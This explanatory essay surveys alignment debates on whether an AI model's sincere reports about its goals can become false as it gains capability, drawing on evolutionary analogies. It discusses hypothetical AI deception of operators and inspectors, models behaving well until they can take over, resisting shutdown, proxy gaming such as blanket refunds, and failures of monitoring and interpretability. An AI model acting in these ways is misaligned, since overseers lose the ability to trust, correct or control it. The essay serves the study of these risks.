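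The most damaging objection is that almost any goal gives people a reason to survive and gather resources. Someone who wants to make art, win wars or worship God needs to stay alive and will usually find more territory useful. So if humans do settle other galaxies, that will be little evidence of whether they kept any particular value that selection gave them. An ancestor who said she hoped her people would last would have been sincere and accurate, and her descendants might well have shared that hope, but the questioner would have learned almost nothing about how those descendants would live.

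## How could an AI model's true report become false as the model grows more capable?

The forager could have answered every question honestly and still told the questioner very little about her descendants' small families. An AI model's report could go out of date in a similar way. Suppose a company asks a model what it wants, and it answers, sincerely and accurately, that it wants to help people and do what the company intends. Neither a lie detector nor a good psychologist would find anything wrong with the answer. The model then becomes much more capable, and a year later the answer is no longer true.

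A model's true report could become false in at least four ways. The model might gain new options that let it pursue what it wants without doing what the company was trying to reward. It might learn that something the company would hate serves a goal it already has. It might think about its goals and change its mind about what they are. Or the company might change the model's goals by training it further.

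### New options can separate a proxy from the objective

Suppose a company trains a customer-service model on customer ratings. At first the model can only answer questions, so the best way to get a good rating is to solve the customer's problem. The model comes to want customers to leave happy, and says so when asked. Then the company lets it issue refunds. People like getting their money back, so the model starts giving refunds to everyone, including people whose problems it could have fixed in a minute.

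The model still wants customers to leave happy, so its statement is still true in a narrow sense. But the company took it to mean that the model wanted what the company wanted, and that is now false. Similarly, in Soares's condom example, people wanted sex both before and after condoms were invented, but condoms separated sex from having children.

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong writes in an email that AI systems tend to learn simple proxies, which stop working when the system gets smarter or the world changes. Soares reprints the email in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022).

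Armstrong's team built a small test of this, using pictures of faces with a word written on them. In the labelled pictures, the expression always matches the word, so a program that sorts them perfectly might be using the face or the word. If it could talk, it could truthfully say that it sorts happy pictures from sad ones. The difference between the two rules matters only when the program is given a smiling face with "SAD" written on it. Armstrong wants the program to detect at that point that both rules fit everything it has learned, and to ask a person which one is right. He hopes more advanced systems could update their goals this way whenever their understanding of the world improves.

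Soares thinks it is worth building systems that ask about ambiguous cases, but he doesn't see how this would make a very capable system pursue a goal its developers chose. One difficulty is that the customer-service model would ask about refunds only if it considered them ambiguous, and a model that wants happy customers would see no ambiguity in a refund that makes a customer happy.

### New knowledge can make an unwanted act useful

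An AI model might run a factory with the goal of keeping it running. If the factory's owners ask whether it would ever hide faults from safety inspectors, it might truthfully answer that it has no reason to. If it then learns that inspectors close factories that report faults, it will have a reason to hide them, even though its goal hasn't changed.

Soares thinks deception is hard to prevent in large part because deceiving its operators could help an AI achieve its goals. If it would, that is a fact about the world, and an AI that is good at discovering facts will probably discover it. Developers could try to give the AI goals that deception would never serve, but he thinks this is as hard as solving alignment completely. Otherwise, they have to stop the AI from noticing that deception would help or from acting on it.

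To show why he doubts that they could stop it from noticing, Soares imagines developers trying to keep an AI from learning that the Earth is round. This is easy while the AI is dull, because they can feed it the writings of people who think the Earth is flat. But as it learns more, it may repeat the reasoning of Eratosthenes, a Greek scholar of the 3rd century BC. At noon on the summer solstice, the Sun was directly overhead at Syene in southern Egypt, so upright objects there cast no shadow. In Alexandria, far to the north, shadows showed that the Sun was about 7.2 degrees from overhead. If the Sun is so far away that its rays are nearly parallel, the ground between the two cities must curve by 7.2 degrees, which is a fiftieth of a full circle. Eratosthenes put the distance between the cities at about 5,000 stadia (a Greek unit of length), so the distance around the Earth would be

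50 × 5,000 = 250,000 stadia

An AI that knows some trigonometry and has observations from both cities can work this out even if nobody tells it that the Earth is round. The developers can't solve the problem by training it not to use trigonometry, because they need it to be good at trigonometry.

Training changes a model gradually, but Soares argues that an AI can become sure the Earth is round without first having a faint suspicion that developers could catch and train away. The AI gets better at trigonometry, then at understanding shadows, then at mapping Egypt, and then at combining ideas from different subjects. Each step looks like harmless progress, but once the AI has all these skills, it can reach the conclusion all at once. If the developers block one route to it, the AI may find another, because so many other facts depend on the shape of the Earth.

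That leaves the hope that the AI will know deception would help it but won't use that knowledge. Soares replies with the example of Paul Tibbets, who dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. His mother probably taught him not to hurt people. Soares imagines an observer who sees the young Tibbets nursing an injured sparrow and concludes that he would never commit murder. The boy would presumably have said the same, and meant it. Soares argues that training can make someone recoil from an act in the forms they have encountered, but they may later come to see the act in a way that doesn't trigger that reaction.

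Soares is more convincing about knowledge than about conduct. Shadows, eclipses and ships on the horizon are all evidence against a flat Earth, so an intelligent AI would have repeated reasons to give up that belief. But no evidence contradicts a dislike of lying, because it isn't a belief about the world. Many people know when a lie would benefit them and still don't tell it. Soares admits that he hasn't done much to defend the comparison between discovering truths and exploiting advantages. To complete the argument, he needs a reason to think that an AI's good motives won't grow stronger along with its intelligence.

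### Why would abilities carry over better than goals?

Soares thinks that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think. A model that makes mistakes in arithmetic will fail at bookkeeping, navigation and engineering, so training on any of these will correct the mistakes. The rules of arithmetic work just as well for problems the model has never seen. The same goes for other habits of accurate reasoning. Soares compares good thinking to a valley that systems slide into from many starting points.

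Soares calls a model's goal a "free parameter", meaning that the pressure to think well leaves it open, because accurate thinking is useful for nearly any goal. A model whose goal is to solve problems and a model whose goal is to make customers happy will both do better if they learn statistics, but the second model won't learn from statistics that its goal is wrong. Soares also expects better thinking to weaken some of the restraints from training. For example, a model that has learned to let people switch it off may realize that it can't achieve much once it is off.

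In Soares's story, the staff of an imaginary company called OpenMind decide that alignment was easy because their model learns to answer moral questions, such as whether to poison its operator's opponent, as easily as any others. Soares thinks they have only measured an ability. Knowing what people consider right depends on understanding people, and he expects models to get better at that regardless of what the models want. He points out that chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but it doesn't follow that a chimpanzee with enhanced intelligence would be more willing than an enhanced squirrel to give up its hunger and eat only for the sake of fitness.

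A company with a perfectly honest model could do better than OpenMind, because it could ask the model whether it wanted to poison anyone and trust the answer. It would then know something about the model's motives as well as its grasp of ethics. But if Soares is right, becoming more capable would not keep the model's motives from changing.

Soares paraphrases an objection from Vivek Hebbar, another AI researcher, and warns that he may have summarized it badly. The objection is that each time training adjusts a model, it rewards the model for achieving what the developers want, so each step should teach the model a little about what to aim for as well as how to achieve it. If the developers could judge results well enough, they could keep training until the model was both capable and aligned.

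Soares replies that this assumes all the model's new abilities come from training. Much of what modern humans can do comes from culture and textbooks, not from genes, and he expects AI systems to gain a lot of ability in ways that teach them nothing about the developers' goals. This reply depends on the comparison with human evolution, which Quintin Pope and Steven Byrnes have criticized in more detail. The reply is most plausible for systems that keep learning while they work, without anyone judging the results. If most new abilities come from training that the developers supervise well, Hebbar's objection is much stronger.

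It is hard to find evidence that would settle this disagreement in time. Soares admits that people who doubt his view now will probably go on doubting it until it is too late, because he doesn't expect much more early evidence. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and perhaps so could seeing AI systems pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn. That is a reasonable answer, but it means good behaviour from today's models does little to test his prediction.

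Developers might hope to read a model's thoughts directly instead of relying on its self-reports, and some researchers want to train a second system to report what the first one has learned. Soares compares this to scanning our ancestors' brains throughout their evolution. For millions of years, a scientist with a scanner would have found hunger but no concept of fitness, and might have planned to correct the hunger once the animals were clever enough to understand why they should eat. Then they developed language and abstract thought, and the scientist couldn't interpret their new ideas with the scanner. Similarly, as an AI grows more capable, misalignments it had never detected in itself could start to matter, and its earlier honest reports would not have mentioned them.

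### Reflection can change what a model takes its goals to be

The essay *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025) describes how a model might discover, by thinking, that its goals are misaligned. Its example is "SuperClaude", a hypothetical future version of the AI company Anthropic's model Claude that can carry out long tasks about as well as a smart, focused person. SuperClaude is helpful, harmless and honest, and it has no hidden plans.

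A user asks SuperClaude to evaluate a product. It divides the work into parts, such as sorting real reviews from fake ones. After finishing each part, it asks itself why it was doing that, which leads it back to the larger task. When the whole evaluation is done, it usually hands over the results. But it might instead ask why it was doing what the user wanted, since it has learned that misunderstanding the purpose of a task leads to bad work. Its training never gave it a written list of ultimate goals to check. Whatever goals it has are implicit in the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so it would have to think to find an answer.

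SuperClaude might reach a harmless conclusion, such as that its goal is to be helpful in the way its creators intended. But it could also decide that being harmless matters most, and that this means forcing people to be safe. Or it could decide that honesty matters most, and devote itself to finding and spreading the truth even if nobody is listening. If the company had asked SuperClaude the day before it reached any of these conclusions whether it wanted to be helpful, harmless and honest, it would have said yes, and that would have accurately described its behavior.

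The essay gives several reasons for hope. A model that starts out nice may well choose nice goals, as people usually do. A kind ten-year-old, for example, is unlikely to become a cruel adult. But the essay cautions that this comparison may be too optimistic, because children have brain mechanisms for empathy that keep working as they grow up, and a language model doesn't. A closer comparison might be expecting a brilliant and very unusual child who grows up in a cult to have the same values at twenty as at four. Companies could also train models not to question their basic goals, or use other systems to check their reasoning. The essay predicts that these measures will help for a while, but expresses doubt that companies in a hurry will apply them thoroughly enough to work indefinitely.

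One reader of the essay objected that people can think about a goal without giving it up. They can ask why they get thirsty, and even wish they didn't, but still get thirsty. The reader thought companies had trained models so heavily to follow instructions that following them might be just as hard to reason away. The writer replied that hunger strikers still feel hungry but act on a goal they adopted by thinking. A model might similarly keep its old habits but act against them when it mattered.

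Reflection could also make goals more stable. An agent with two goals can't put all its effort into both, so it has a reason to decide which matters more and to prevent itself from changing its mind later. The writer once hoped this would make a model's good goals permanent, but now thinks that is unlikely by default, because an agent about to fix its goals permanently has good reason to examine them closely first. Still, a sincere report from a model that had already done this thinking should stay true for longer than one from a model that hadn't.

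As of September 2025, the essay's writer had found no experiment that directly tested what happens when a model reasons about its goals. The essay mentions versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that fairly often told users they were conscious and wanted to survive, but the writer treats these cases as anecdotes and accepts that the models were partly playing a role the conversation suggested. The writer also talked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 through the problem. The model could follow all the arguments but needed a lot of prodding to explore them in depth.

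### Does useful work require this kind of reflection?

This danger would be much easier to avoid if a model could do everything its developers needed without re-examining its goals. Soares and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, discussed the issue at length in late 2022. Karnofsky summarized their conversation in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023), which Soares reviewed.

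Holden Karnofsky and Nate Soares considered a model that could do original research on AI alignment. To make the case as favourable to safety as possible, Karnofsky imagined a language model about a thousand times larger than OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. It learns to predict text so well that it can predict what a particular alignment researcher, Alice, would do next. A little extra training then makes it act exactly as she would. Both agreed that a perfect imitation of Alice would be safe.

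Soares thought the model would probably learn her methods long before it learned her values. At first it would pick up simple facts, such as her favourite colour. To predict what she would do at the limits of human knowledge, it would need to learn her general habits, such as removing obstacles, keeping her options open, and stepping back to ask what she is trying to achieve. People use these habits all the time, so the training text would be full of examples. Her decency would be harder to learn, because most of what she does would also make sense for someone with very different values. Even a person who secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips would avoid murdering people for their money, because doing so would be an ineffective way to get paperclips.

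Soares also thought that original research involves a risky kind of reflection. A researcher who asks whether a project serves her larger aims may end up asking whether those are really her aims. People sometimes realize this way that they never cared about something itself, only about something else that usually came with it. After enough reflection of this kind, the model would be in situations very unlike its training, and Soares expected its habit of avoiding terrible actions to fail there. A lack of progress would lead the model to correct faulty methods, but nothing similar would correct its values.

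Karnofsky disagreed with two parts of this. He thought a realistic amount of training might be enough to teach a model not to do obviously dangerous things, a much smaller task than teaching it everything humans value. He also thought a system could do excellent alignment research while being "dumb in many ways and not particularly 'reflective'". He said the second point might be more important, because if research took a model as far from its training as Soares believed, he would have much less faith in its good behaviour.

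Neither man persuaded the other. Soares was about 85% confident in his view. He said his confidence came from repeatedly imagining how such training would go, with one side proposing ways for the model to go wrong and the other proposing training examples that would have prevented them, and he conceded that this was a frustrating answer. Karnofsky didn't trust Soares to have thought the matter through as well as he believed he had, and noted that several machine learning researchers he had talked to seemed to understand the argument and reject it. But he had come to see it as a plausible way that alignment could be very hard, even with training that looks safe.

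They also discussed what evidence should change their minds. Karnofsky thought Soares should reconsider if models trained in roughly the current way, and still seeming silly in many respects, became the main contributors to serious alignment papers without anything terrible happening. Karnofsky would reconsider if AI systems were often the lead authors of good scientific papers in other fields but produced nothing comparable on alignment. Soares was less hopeful about getting clear evidence, because he thinks much published alignment research is worthless and expected them to disagree about which papers counted.

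A reader who later reviewed the exchange thought neither side had a decisive case, but gave some support to Soares's point about reflection. Thinking about alignment had led the reviewer to think a lot about personal values and hopes for the future. One person's experience doesn't show that a machine would have to work the same way. But if a model did, a company that assigned it alignment work could make its earlier, honest account of its values false.

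### Further training can change the goals themselves

Suppose a company trains a model to be careful. The model says it would rather stop and ask than guess, and this is true. The company then trains it on long programming jobs and rewards it for finishing them. Stopping to ask often means not finishing, so the model learns to guess. Its earlier report was true when the model made it, but it no longer describes how the model behaves.

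The model could not have foreseen this however well it knew itself, because the cause lay in the company's plans. The forager was in the same position if her descendants learned from people she never met to want small families. But the company knows when it retrains a model and can ask again afterwards.

Keeping a report true becomes harder once models have lasting memories. The SuperClaude essay points out that an agent which remembers its conclusions is in a sense training itself while it works. If it comes to interpret its instructions differently during one job, it may carry that interpretation into the next without being retrained.

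The essay's writer argues that training on long tasks mostly teaches a model persistence, rather than making its goals more stable. This training does penalize a model for abandoning a task halfway. But a company will train the model on a wide variety of tasks, so it learns to pursue almost any goal until the job is done, rather than to keep good goals for life. The pressure also fades as soon as the model stops switching goals in training, so the writer expects the model to end up with just enough restraint for the conditions it was trained in. Training on hard problems could even outweigh the training in helpfulness and honesty, and produce a model whose main goal is solving hard problems.

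### The King Lear problem

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), Karnofsky compares a problem with testing AI to the one King Lear faces in Shakespeare's play. Lear asks his three daughters how much they love him before he divides his kingdom. Two of them flatter him, then treat him with contempt once they have power. While people are in control, they decide which AI systems to use and which to modify or shut down, so an AI with ambitious aims of its own might work out that it should behave well until it has a real chance to take over. There is no clean way to test for this, because people are still in control during any test.

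King Lear's two elder daughters presumably knew what they thought of their father. With a perfect lie detector, he could have asked them what they would do with half a kingdom and learned not to give up his power. Karnofsky suggests that researchers who could rule out deception might likewise ask whether an AI system would disempower humans if it had the opportunity.

This would expose a system that was biding its time. But suppose Lear had a daughter who loved him, truthfully said she would look after him, and changed after several years of ruling. She would have passed the test. A ruler gains new options, learns things she didn't know, and reconsiders what she wants, and an honest AI that gained power could change in the same ways. Karnofsky's question is better than asking a model whether it shares our aims, because it is about what the model would do with power. But the model would still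 have to predict its own behaviour in a situation it had never faced, as the mothers in the Paris hospital did before they had spent a week with their babies.

Soares also doubts that a model's honesty would survive a large gain in ability. He explains why in an imaginary conversation with Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher interested in truthful AI, and warns that he may be misrepresenting Cotton-Barratt. Soares says that nobody knows how to build a very capable system that reliably pursues even a simple physical goal, such as making as much diamond as possible. Telling the truth is more complicated, because it depends on what the listener believes and on which simplifications would mislead. If developers could keep a system truthful through a sharp left turn, he argues, they would have solved most of the problem of keeping it pointed at any goal.

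Honesty might be easier to preserve than other goals. Soares says he has seen Cotton-Barratt mention this idea only when prompted, which he doesn't find promising. Unless the idea is right, a company has no ideal time to question a model. Before the model becomes more capable, its answer will be honest but may soon be out of date. Afterwards, its answer will be current, but the company can no longer be sure that it is honest.

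## Where does the comparison between natural selection and AI training fail?

The argument from the ancestor works only if AI training resembles natural selection in the respects that matter. Steven Byrnes (2025) leans towards pessimism about AI, but in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* he thinks evolution works too differently from AI training to teach many detailed lessons about it. Some of the differences give developers better reasons to believe a model than the questioner had to believe the forager, while others give them worse reasons.

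### Models understand what their developers want

The forager couldn't say whether she wanted copies of her genes, because she had no concept of genes. A language model is in a better position to answer such questions about itself. Before a company trains it to behave in any particular way, it learns to predict an enormous amount of human writing, and it can't do that well without learning what people mean by words like "honesty" and "helpfulness".

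In an essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, written shortly before he started a job at Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that selection couldn't aim human motives directly at fitness because nobody had the concept until recently. Models acquire concepts like honesty early in their development, and Carlsmith thinks this makes those concepts more likely to shape the models' motives. Researchers who look inside models often find concepts that people recognize, though he warns that these findings are a biased sample. Fairly basic training has also produced good behaviour that carries over reasonably well to new situations. He complains that some people treat every case of AI misbehaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat good behaviour as evidence that it's easy.

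Carlsmith admits that a model can know what honesty is without caring about it. Human history is a reason to take this possibility seriously. People 50,000 years ago had a concept close to fitness, because they could count their grandchildren and compare the number with their neighbours'. Yet selection didn't make grandchildren anyone's overriding goal. Most people are glad to have a few but wouldn't want a hundred. Tsimane women, for example, wanted far fewer children than they were on course to have.

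There are several possible reasons why selection did not make humans value reproductive success itself. Working out how an afternoon with a friend will affect the number of your grandchildren takes a lot of thought, and early humans may have done better by simply enjoying their friends' company. They may also have known too little to make such plans succeed. Hunger and affection came first, and selection tends to modify what already exists. Genes also influence ideas only indirectly. A gene can change how a brain grows, but the brain has to learn from experience what a grandchild is, so there may never have been a mutation that made people care more about that idea.

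The last explanation applies much less to AI, because training directly adjusts the numbers that a model uses to represent ideas and so can turn a concept into a motive more directly. The other explanations apply more evenly to selection and training, since models also have limited time to think and training also tends to build on whatever is already there. The case of the grandchildren shows that having a concept isn't enough to make someone care about it, but it doesn't show that AI training will fail where selection did.

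The main benefit for self-reports is that developers can ask directly about what they care about. A company can ask a model whether it wants to be honest, whereas the questioner had to ask the forager about children instead of fitness. The model's answer is more trustworthy than the forager's in this respect because it's less likely to rest on a misunderstanding.

### Training shapes what models say about themselves

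The forager's neighbours may have rewarded her for sounding like a devoted mother, but nobody rewarded her for saying she valued fitness. AI companies do train models on how they describe themselves. A model that says it wants to help people may be reporting what it wants, or it may have learned that people expect those words.

It is hard to tell which of these lessons a model has learned. One contributor to the discussion of *Will capabilities generalise more?* (2022) imagines asking a model whether it hates dogs. The model says yes, but when asked whether it has just admitted to hating dogs, it says no. Perhaps it lied because it had learned from human writing that a person would lie at that point. If the trainer catches the lie and penalizes it, the model may learn to be honest, or to be honest in cases where a human would lie, or something completely alien. The trainer might see the same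 improvement whichever of these it learned.

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason to expect models to be less deeply honest than people. They point out that a genome is too small to hold a complete guide to lying. Human DNA has about three billion letters at two bits each, which comes to about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Our ancestors also had to seem honest before they were clever enough to work out when a lie was safe. Making people care about honesty was a simple way to make them seem honest, so selection sometimes produced people who really did care.

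A language model has far more room for information than the genome does. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, over a thousand times as much. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training can fill this space with a vast range of conversational patterns, so a model can learn what an honest person would say without becoming honest. They compare the model to someone locked in a box with trillions of conversations between aliens, who could learn to predict what the aliens say when drunk without getting drunk.

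They accept that AI training also has some preference for simple solutions. A general habit of telling the truth may be simpler than a separate pattern for each kind of conversation, so a model could still end up honest. But the forager's sincerity was backed by a long history of living among people who cared about honesty, which a model lacks.

Even a model that isn't trying to deceive might not introspect when asked about its aims. John Wentworth (2022), in *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think*, defends this view in a discussion with Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher. Shlegeris suggests asking a model, every five minutes if necessary, whether it is an unaligned AI and whether letting it keep running will leave humans disempowered. He thinks many misaligned models could answer correctly well before they became powerful enough to kill everyone. He also thinks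 a wrong answer from such a model would probably be deliberate, and that researchers who could read its thoughts might catch it.

Wentworth replies by imagining that someone types these questions into GPT-3. The model predicts the text that would usually follow such a question on the internet. A researcher examines its inner workings and correctly finds that it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Her boss then concludes that they can trust the answer, even though it has nothing to do with whether the model is aligned. Developers haven't trained the model to answer from its internal picture of the world, and Wentworth says they have no idea how to. He expects later models, with different training, to fail in much the same way.

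The forager, too, may have explained her choices using theories she had picked up from her neighbours. But when she said she wanted her children to live, she was describing a feeling she had every day. Developers can't assume a model's words are connected to its motives in a similar way, so its report deserves less trust than hers on this point.

Shlegeris agrees with Wentworth about GPT-3 but thinks a dangerous model would be different, because it would also have to do well on the tasks its developers set, such as answering questions to the satisfaction of human judges. He doesn't see how it could do both without thinking about deception. Another participant asks why developers should expect a model to design a working fusion generator if they can't get it to say whether they will like the results. The researcher Ramana Kumar answers that tests can show whether a generator works, but no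 comparable test shows whether people will be happy with its consequences. Developers could reward a model for criticisms that make them see a plan's drawbacks, but a persuasive model could then make good plans look bad.

Some researchers are trying to solve the problem directly by finding ways to get a model to report what it knows, which they call eliciting latent knowledge. Wentworth thinks this work asks the right questions, and that companies would use a reliable method if someone found one. Such a method would expose a model that knew its plan would harm people but didn't care. But a model might not realize its plan is harmful, just as the forager couldn't have foreseen that her descendants would have small families. Another participant, leogao, points out that the method wouldn't help in that case.

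Wentworth's example fits GPT-3 better than it fits later assistants, which receive much more training in answering questions. But a model can answer questions about history and physics well without drawing on any information about its own aims. Developers can at least test whether a model reports its aims accurately by giving it a known aim and then asking about it, which nobody could have done with the forager. Li and colleagues ran such a test with a flight-booking objective.

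### Would it have helped to have a designer?

Natural selection had no overseer who could check our ancestors' motives and correct them, but AI developers can watch a model, question it, look inside it and retrain it. To explore how much this might help, Byrnes imagines an intelligent designer in place of evolution.

The designer is a demigod called Ev. About 100,000 years ago, she sets out to create humans who will each have about as much reproductive success as they can, given how everyone else behaves. She gives them brains that learn throughout life and drives that guide the learning. For example, injuries hurt so that people will avoid them, and new places are interesting so that people will explore. Sugar tastes good, especially when people are hungry. Ev tests her design on groups of humans in Africa and adjusts it until they do well. Then she leaves them alone and comes back in 2025.

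Byrnes prefers this story to ordinary evolution because it more closely resembles how he expects developers to build advanced AI. Ev's design corresponds to the code that programmers write, and a person's learning during life corresponds to an AI's training.

Many things people do would surprise Ev. Some people care intensely about the position of Jupiter. Others dislike parts of her design and change them, taking Ozempic to reduce their hunger or hormones to prevent pregnancy. People now satisfy their drive to explore by staying indoors and playing video games set in imaginary landscapes. Byrnes points out that technology, such as ice cream, social media and fentanyl, often lets people satisfy their drives more directly than before. He thinks this has mostly not happened to our strongest social values so far, but worries about what will happen as artificial friends improve.

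Ev wouldn't be surprised that people don't aim at fitness, because nobody in her African tests had heard of it. She would not have foreseen how much this came to matter once people could remake their surroundings. If she had interviewed the test groups, they would have told her truthfully that they liked sweet food, enjoyed seeing new places and loved their children. Most people today would give the same answers, but she could have recorded them all and still not have predicted ice cream or video games.

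One reader of the review points out that much has stayed the same: people still try hard to avoid pain and injury, even though they face new dangers such as cars. The reader expects that a much more capable AI would do some wild and unexpected things but wouldn't try to kill humans, because almost all AI systems are strongly trained against it. If Ev had asked people whether they wanted to avoid injury, their answer would still be true today. This suggests that some reports, perhaps those about strong dislikes, predict later behavior better than others. But Ev's people also take dangerous drugs for pleasure, so they don't always act on even a strong dislike of injury.

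Another reader argues that developers can describe what they want in far more detail than Ev could. She gave people a few crude desires, whereas models learn from millions of personal stories, court judgments and works of philosophy. This reader also expects models to improve fairly gradually, which would let developers find what one model lacks and correct it in the next.

Byrnes replies that he is less worried about gradual improvement by developers than about AI systems that can keep learning on their own, as humanity did. Humans have much the same brains as they did 100,000 years ago, but they went from stone tools to nuclear weapons without outside help. When he wrote, models were improving because people kept giving them better training. If systems that keep learning on their own arrive, developers may be able to infer little from earlier models about what the new ones will come to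 want.

He supports testing models before release but doubts that it can give developers much confidence. Even with humans, whose behaviour he has seen a great deal of and whose minds he can study through his own, he has very little idea what they will be like in the future. Supervising a model while it works seems more promising to him, because developers can check on it much more often than Ev, who stayed away for 100,000 years.

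Researchers' tools for looking inside models are also improving. Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing a podcast interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, describes "persona vectors". Researchers find these by comparing a model's internal activity when it shows a trait, such as flattery or malice, with its activity when it doesn't. They can then watch for the trait, or strengthen or weaken it. A persona vector doesn't reveal everything that a model understands by a complicated idea such as evil, but researchers can use it to influence the associated behaviour. Evans has also worked on "activation oracles", language models that learn to describe a model's internal activity.

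All this makes a model's report more trustworthy than the forager's. Developers can compare what the model says with what they find inside it, and they can ask again after every change. The advantage shrinks if the model understands its work much better than the developers do. Byrnes argues that a model could describe the same plan favourably or unfavourably, and that deciding which facts are worth mentioning already takes good values. He warns that people who rely on a model to explain its plans may think they are making the decisions when nobody is in control.

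### Did humans leap ahead for reasons peculiar to evolution?

The forager's answer stopped being a good guide because human life changed so much after she gave it. If AI systems will never go through a comparable change, her case is weak evidence about them. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope argues that humanity's sudden progress had a cause that AI developers have no reason to reproduce.

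Most animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die. Their offspring inherit genes and have to start learning again. Humans can pass some of what they learn to the next generation through culture. Pope estimates how much difference this makes. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, then over a 20-year generation it makes

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion adjustments

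Natural selection adjusts the genes once per generation, while people learn throughout their lives. Even if people pass on only one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. On this account, brains had been improving steadily for a long time, and human abilities rose sharply when people found a way to preserve what they had learned.

AI developers don't discard knowledge on the scale that evolution does when organisms die. They put most of their computing power into training a single large model, rather than training millions of small ones and deleting each in turn. They do usually train new models from scratch, but each leading model uses so much more computing power than the last that reusing the earlier training would add relatively little. Pope says that to repeat evolution's failure, developers would have to build a learning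 system whose goals didn't include human values, have it do billions of times more learning than the process supervising it, and let it run without intervening. He argues that because evolution failed for these specific reasons, its failure isn't evidence that AI training will fail the same way.

Pope also objects to the usual comparison between ancient and modern humans, in which evolution trained humans in one environment and then deployed them in another. People learn all their lives, so someone who grows up in a modern city has had different training from someone who grew up in a forager band. To Pope, they are like two models with the same starting design and different training data, so the difference in their behaviour doesn't show what either would do if its surroundings changed.

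Evidence from Matlab in Bangladesh supports this serious objection to the thought experiment. The women there were already adults when they were offered modern contraception, so they are a better example of people whose options changed after they had learned what they wanted. Births fell, but by much less than they have since fallen in many countries. An ancestor's report might have proved much more accurate about herself than about people like her.

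The objection matters less when a company relies on an old model's report to judge a new one. The new model has different training, just as the forager's descendants had different upbringings, so Pope's argument is a reason not to apply the old report to the new model at all. The argument is a reason to trust the report more if the company keeps using the same model and gives it new tools.

Byrnes thinks Pope explains only part of what culture did. Progress requires people to come up with ideas, share them, pick out the good ones, and keep building on those. Pope focuses on how quickly humans pass on ideas, and rightly notes that language models can do this too. But an AI that shares ideas and can't tell which are good may just fill the internet with nonsense.

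Byrnes illustrates what this ability adds by imagining a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, though nobody gave them any new information, because they can tell which ideas make sense. AlphaZero, an AI system, also learned to play chess better without human examples, but it relied on a chess program that determined who had won. Programs can now check mathematical proofs in a similar way. No program can settle questions about military strategy, moral philosophy or how to run a business, but people can still make some judgements about them.

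In early 2025, Byrnes thought the publicly available models couldn't yet do all three things together to any significant degree. He warned that new developments might make this claim outdated, and it is too old to settle what current models can do. His prediction doesn't depend on when AIs gain these abilities. He expects that an AI that can come up with ideas, judge them and build on them in any field will be able to go far beyond what people know, and will keep discovering options that its training never covered. Like Soares, he expects reality to correct the AI's mistakes about the world but not its values.

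Pope thinks rapid progress could happen if AI systems help with AI research or gather and improve their own training data. He expects most alignment methods to keep working in the first case. He lists eight alignment methods and eleven recent technical advances, and says he doesn't expect any of the advances to seriously undermine any of the methods. He urges researchers to check these combinations, which they can do now. But even if all 88 combinations work, the advances are modest compared with the change Byrnes has in mind.

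Pope is more worried about AI systems that improve their own training data, because values depend heavily on data and repeated rounds of training could have strange effects. He still considers the risk manageable, because training a model to act in a certain way mainly makes it act similarly in similar situations. Qureshi's account of Evans's research suggests that this may not always be enough. Companies often train cheaper models on the output of better ones. If the original model is misaligned, its unwanted traits can survive in subtler patterns even after the company removes the obviously bad output, and they may appear in one new model but not another.

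### Is it easier to judge well than to act well?

Many people who expect a sharp left turn, including Soares, think abilities carry over to new situations better than alignment does. Beren Millidge's *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) argues the opposite. Millidge was reading about a common way of training language models, in which one model learns to produce answers and another, the reward model, scores them. The researchers suggested in passing that the reward model usually generalizes better to unfamiliar cases than the model producing the answers.

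Millidge thinks this reflects the general truth that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Reward models are often small additions to much larger models, but they work well. Checking a mathematical proof is usually far easier than finding one. A cautious judge can also treat anything uncertain as bad, whereas someone trying to achieve a goal has to take the right risks. Children know what they want long before they know how to get it, even in new situations. Byrnes, arguing the same side, says he is firmly against making a super-plague even though he has no idea how to make one.

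If Millidge is right, a model's self-reports could be useful now even about acts it can't yet perform. The forager's self-reports might have been useful in the same way. She couldn't have invented the contraceptive pill, but if the questioner had described it, she could probably have said whether she would want a few years' rest between babies.

A less convincing reason Millidge gives is that people's problems rarely come from mistaking a bad outcome for a good one. Many mothers in the Paris hospital seem to have misjudged how they would feel about keeping their babies. People may judge familiar outcomes well and still be wrong about outcomes they've never experienced.

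A model can also judge something to be good without wanting it. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that AI training's bias toward simple solutions helps a model that acts intelligently in training to act intelligently elsewhere, but does less to keep it acting in line with human values. On this view, the main danger is that a model will know what its supervisors want and do something else, rather than that it will misunderstand them.

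Millidge accepts that nobody has settled which values to give an AI, and says he doesn't fully understand how to instil them. He also warns that a powerful model might find and exploit mistakes in the system that scores it. So his argument better supports the claim that a model's judgements will remain sensible as it becomes more capable than the claim that the model will keep acting on those judgements.

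Carlsmith thinks developers can accept some imperfection in a model because the standard it has to meet is lower than maximizing fitness. Fitness has no upper limit, so a woman who raises four children falls short if she could have raised five. Almost any mixture of human desires will fail by that standard. A company only needs a model that follows instructions safely and turns down chances to seize power or resist being shut down. Carlsmith compares this to image recognition programs, which make some mistakes that no human would make but can still be reliable enough to use.

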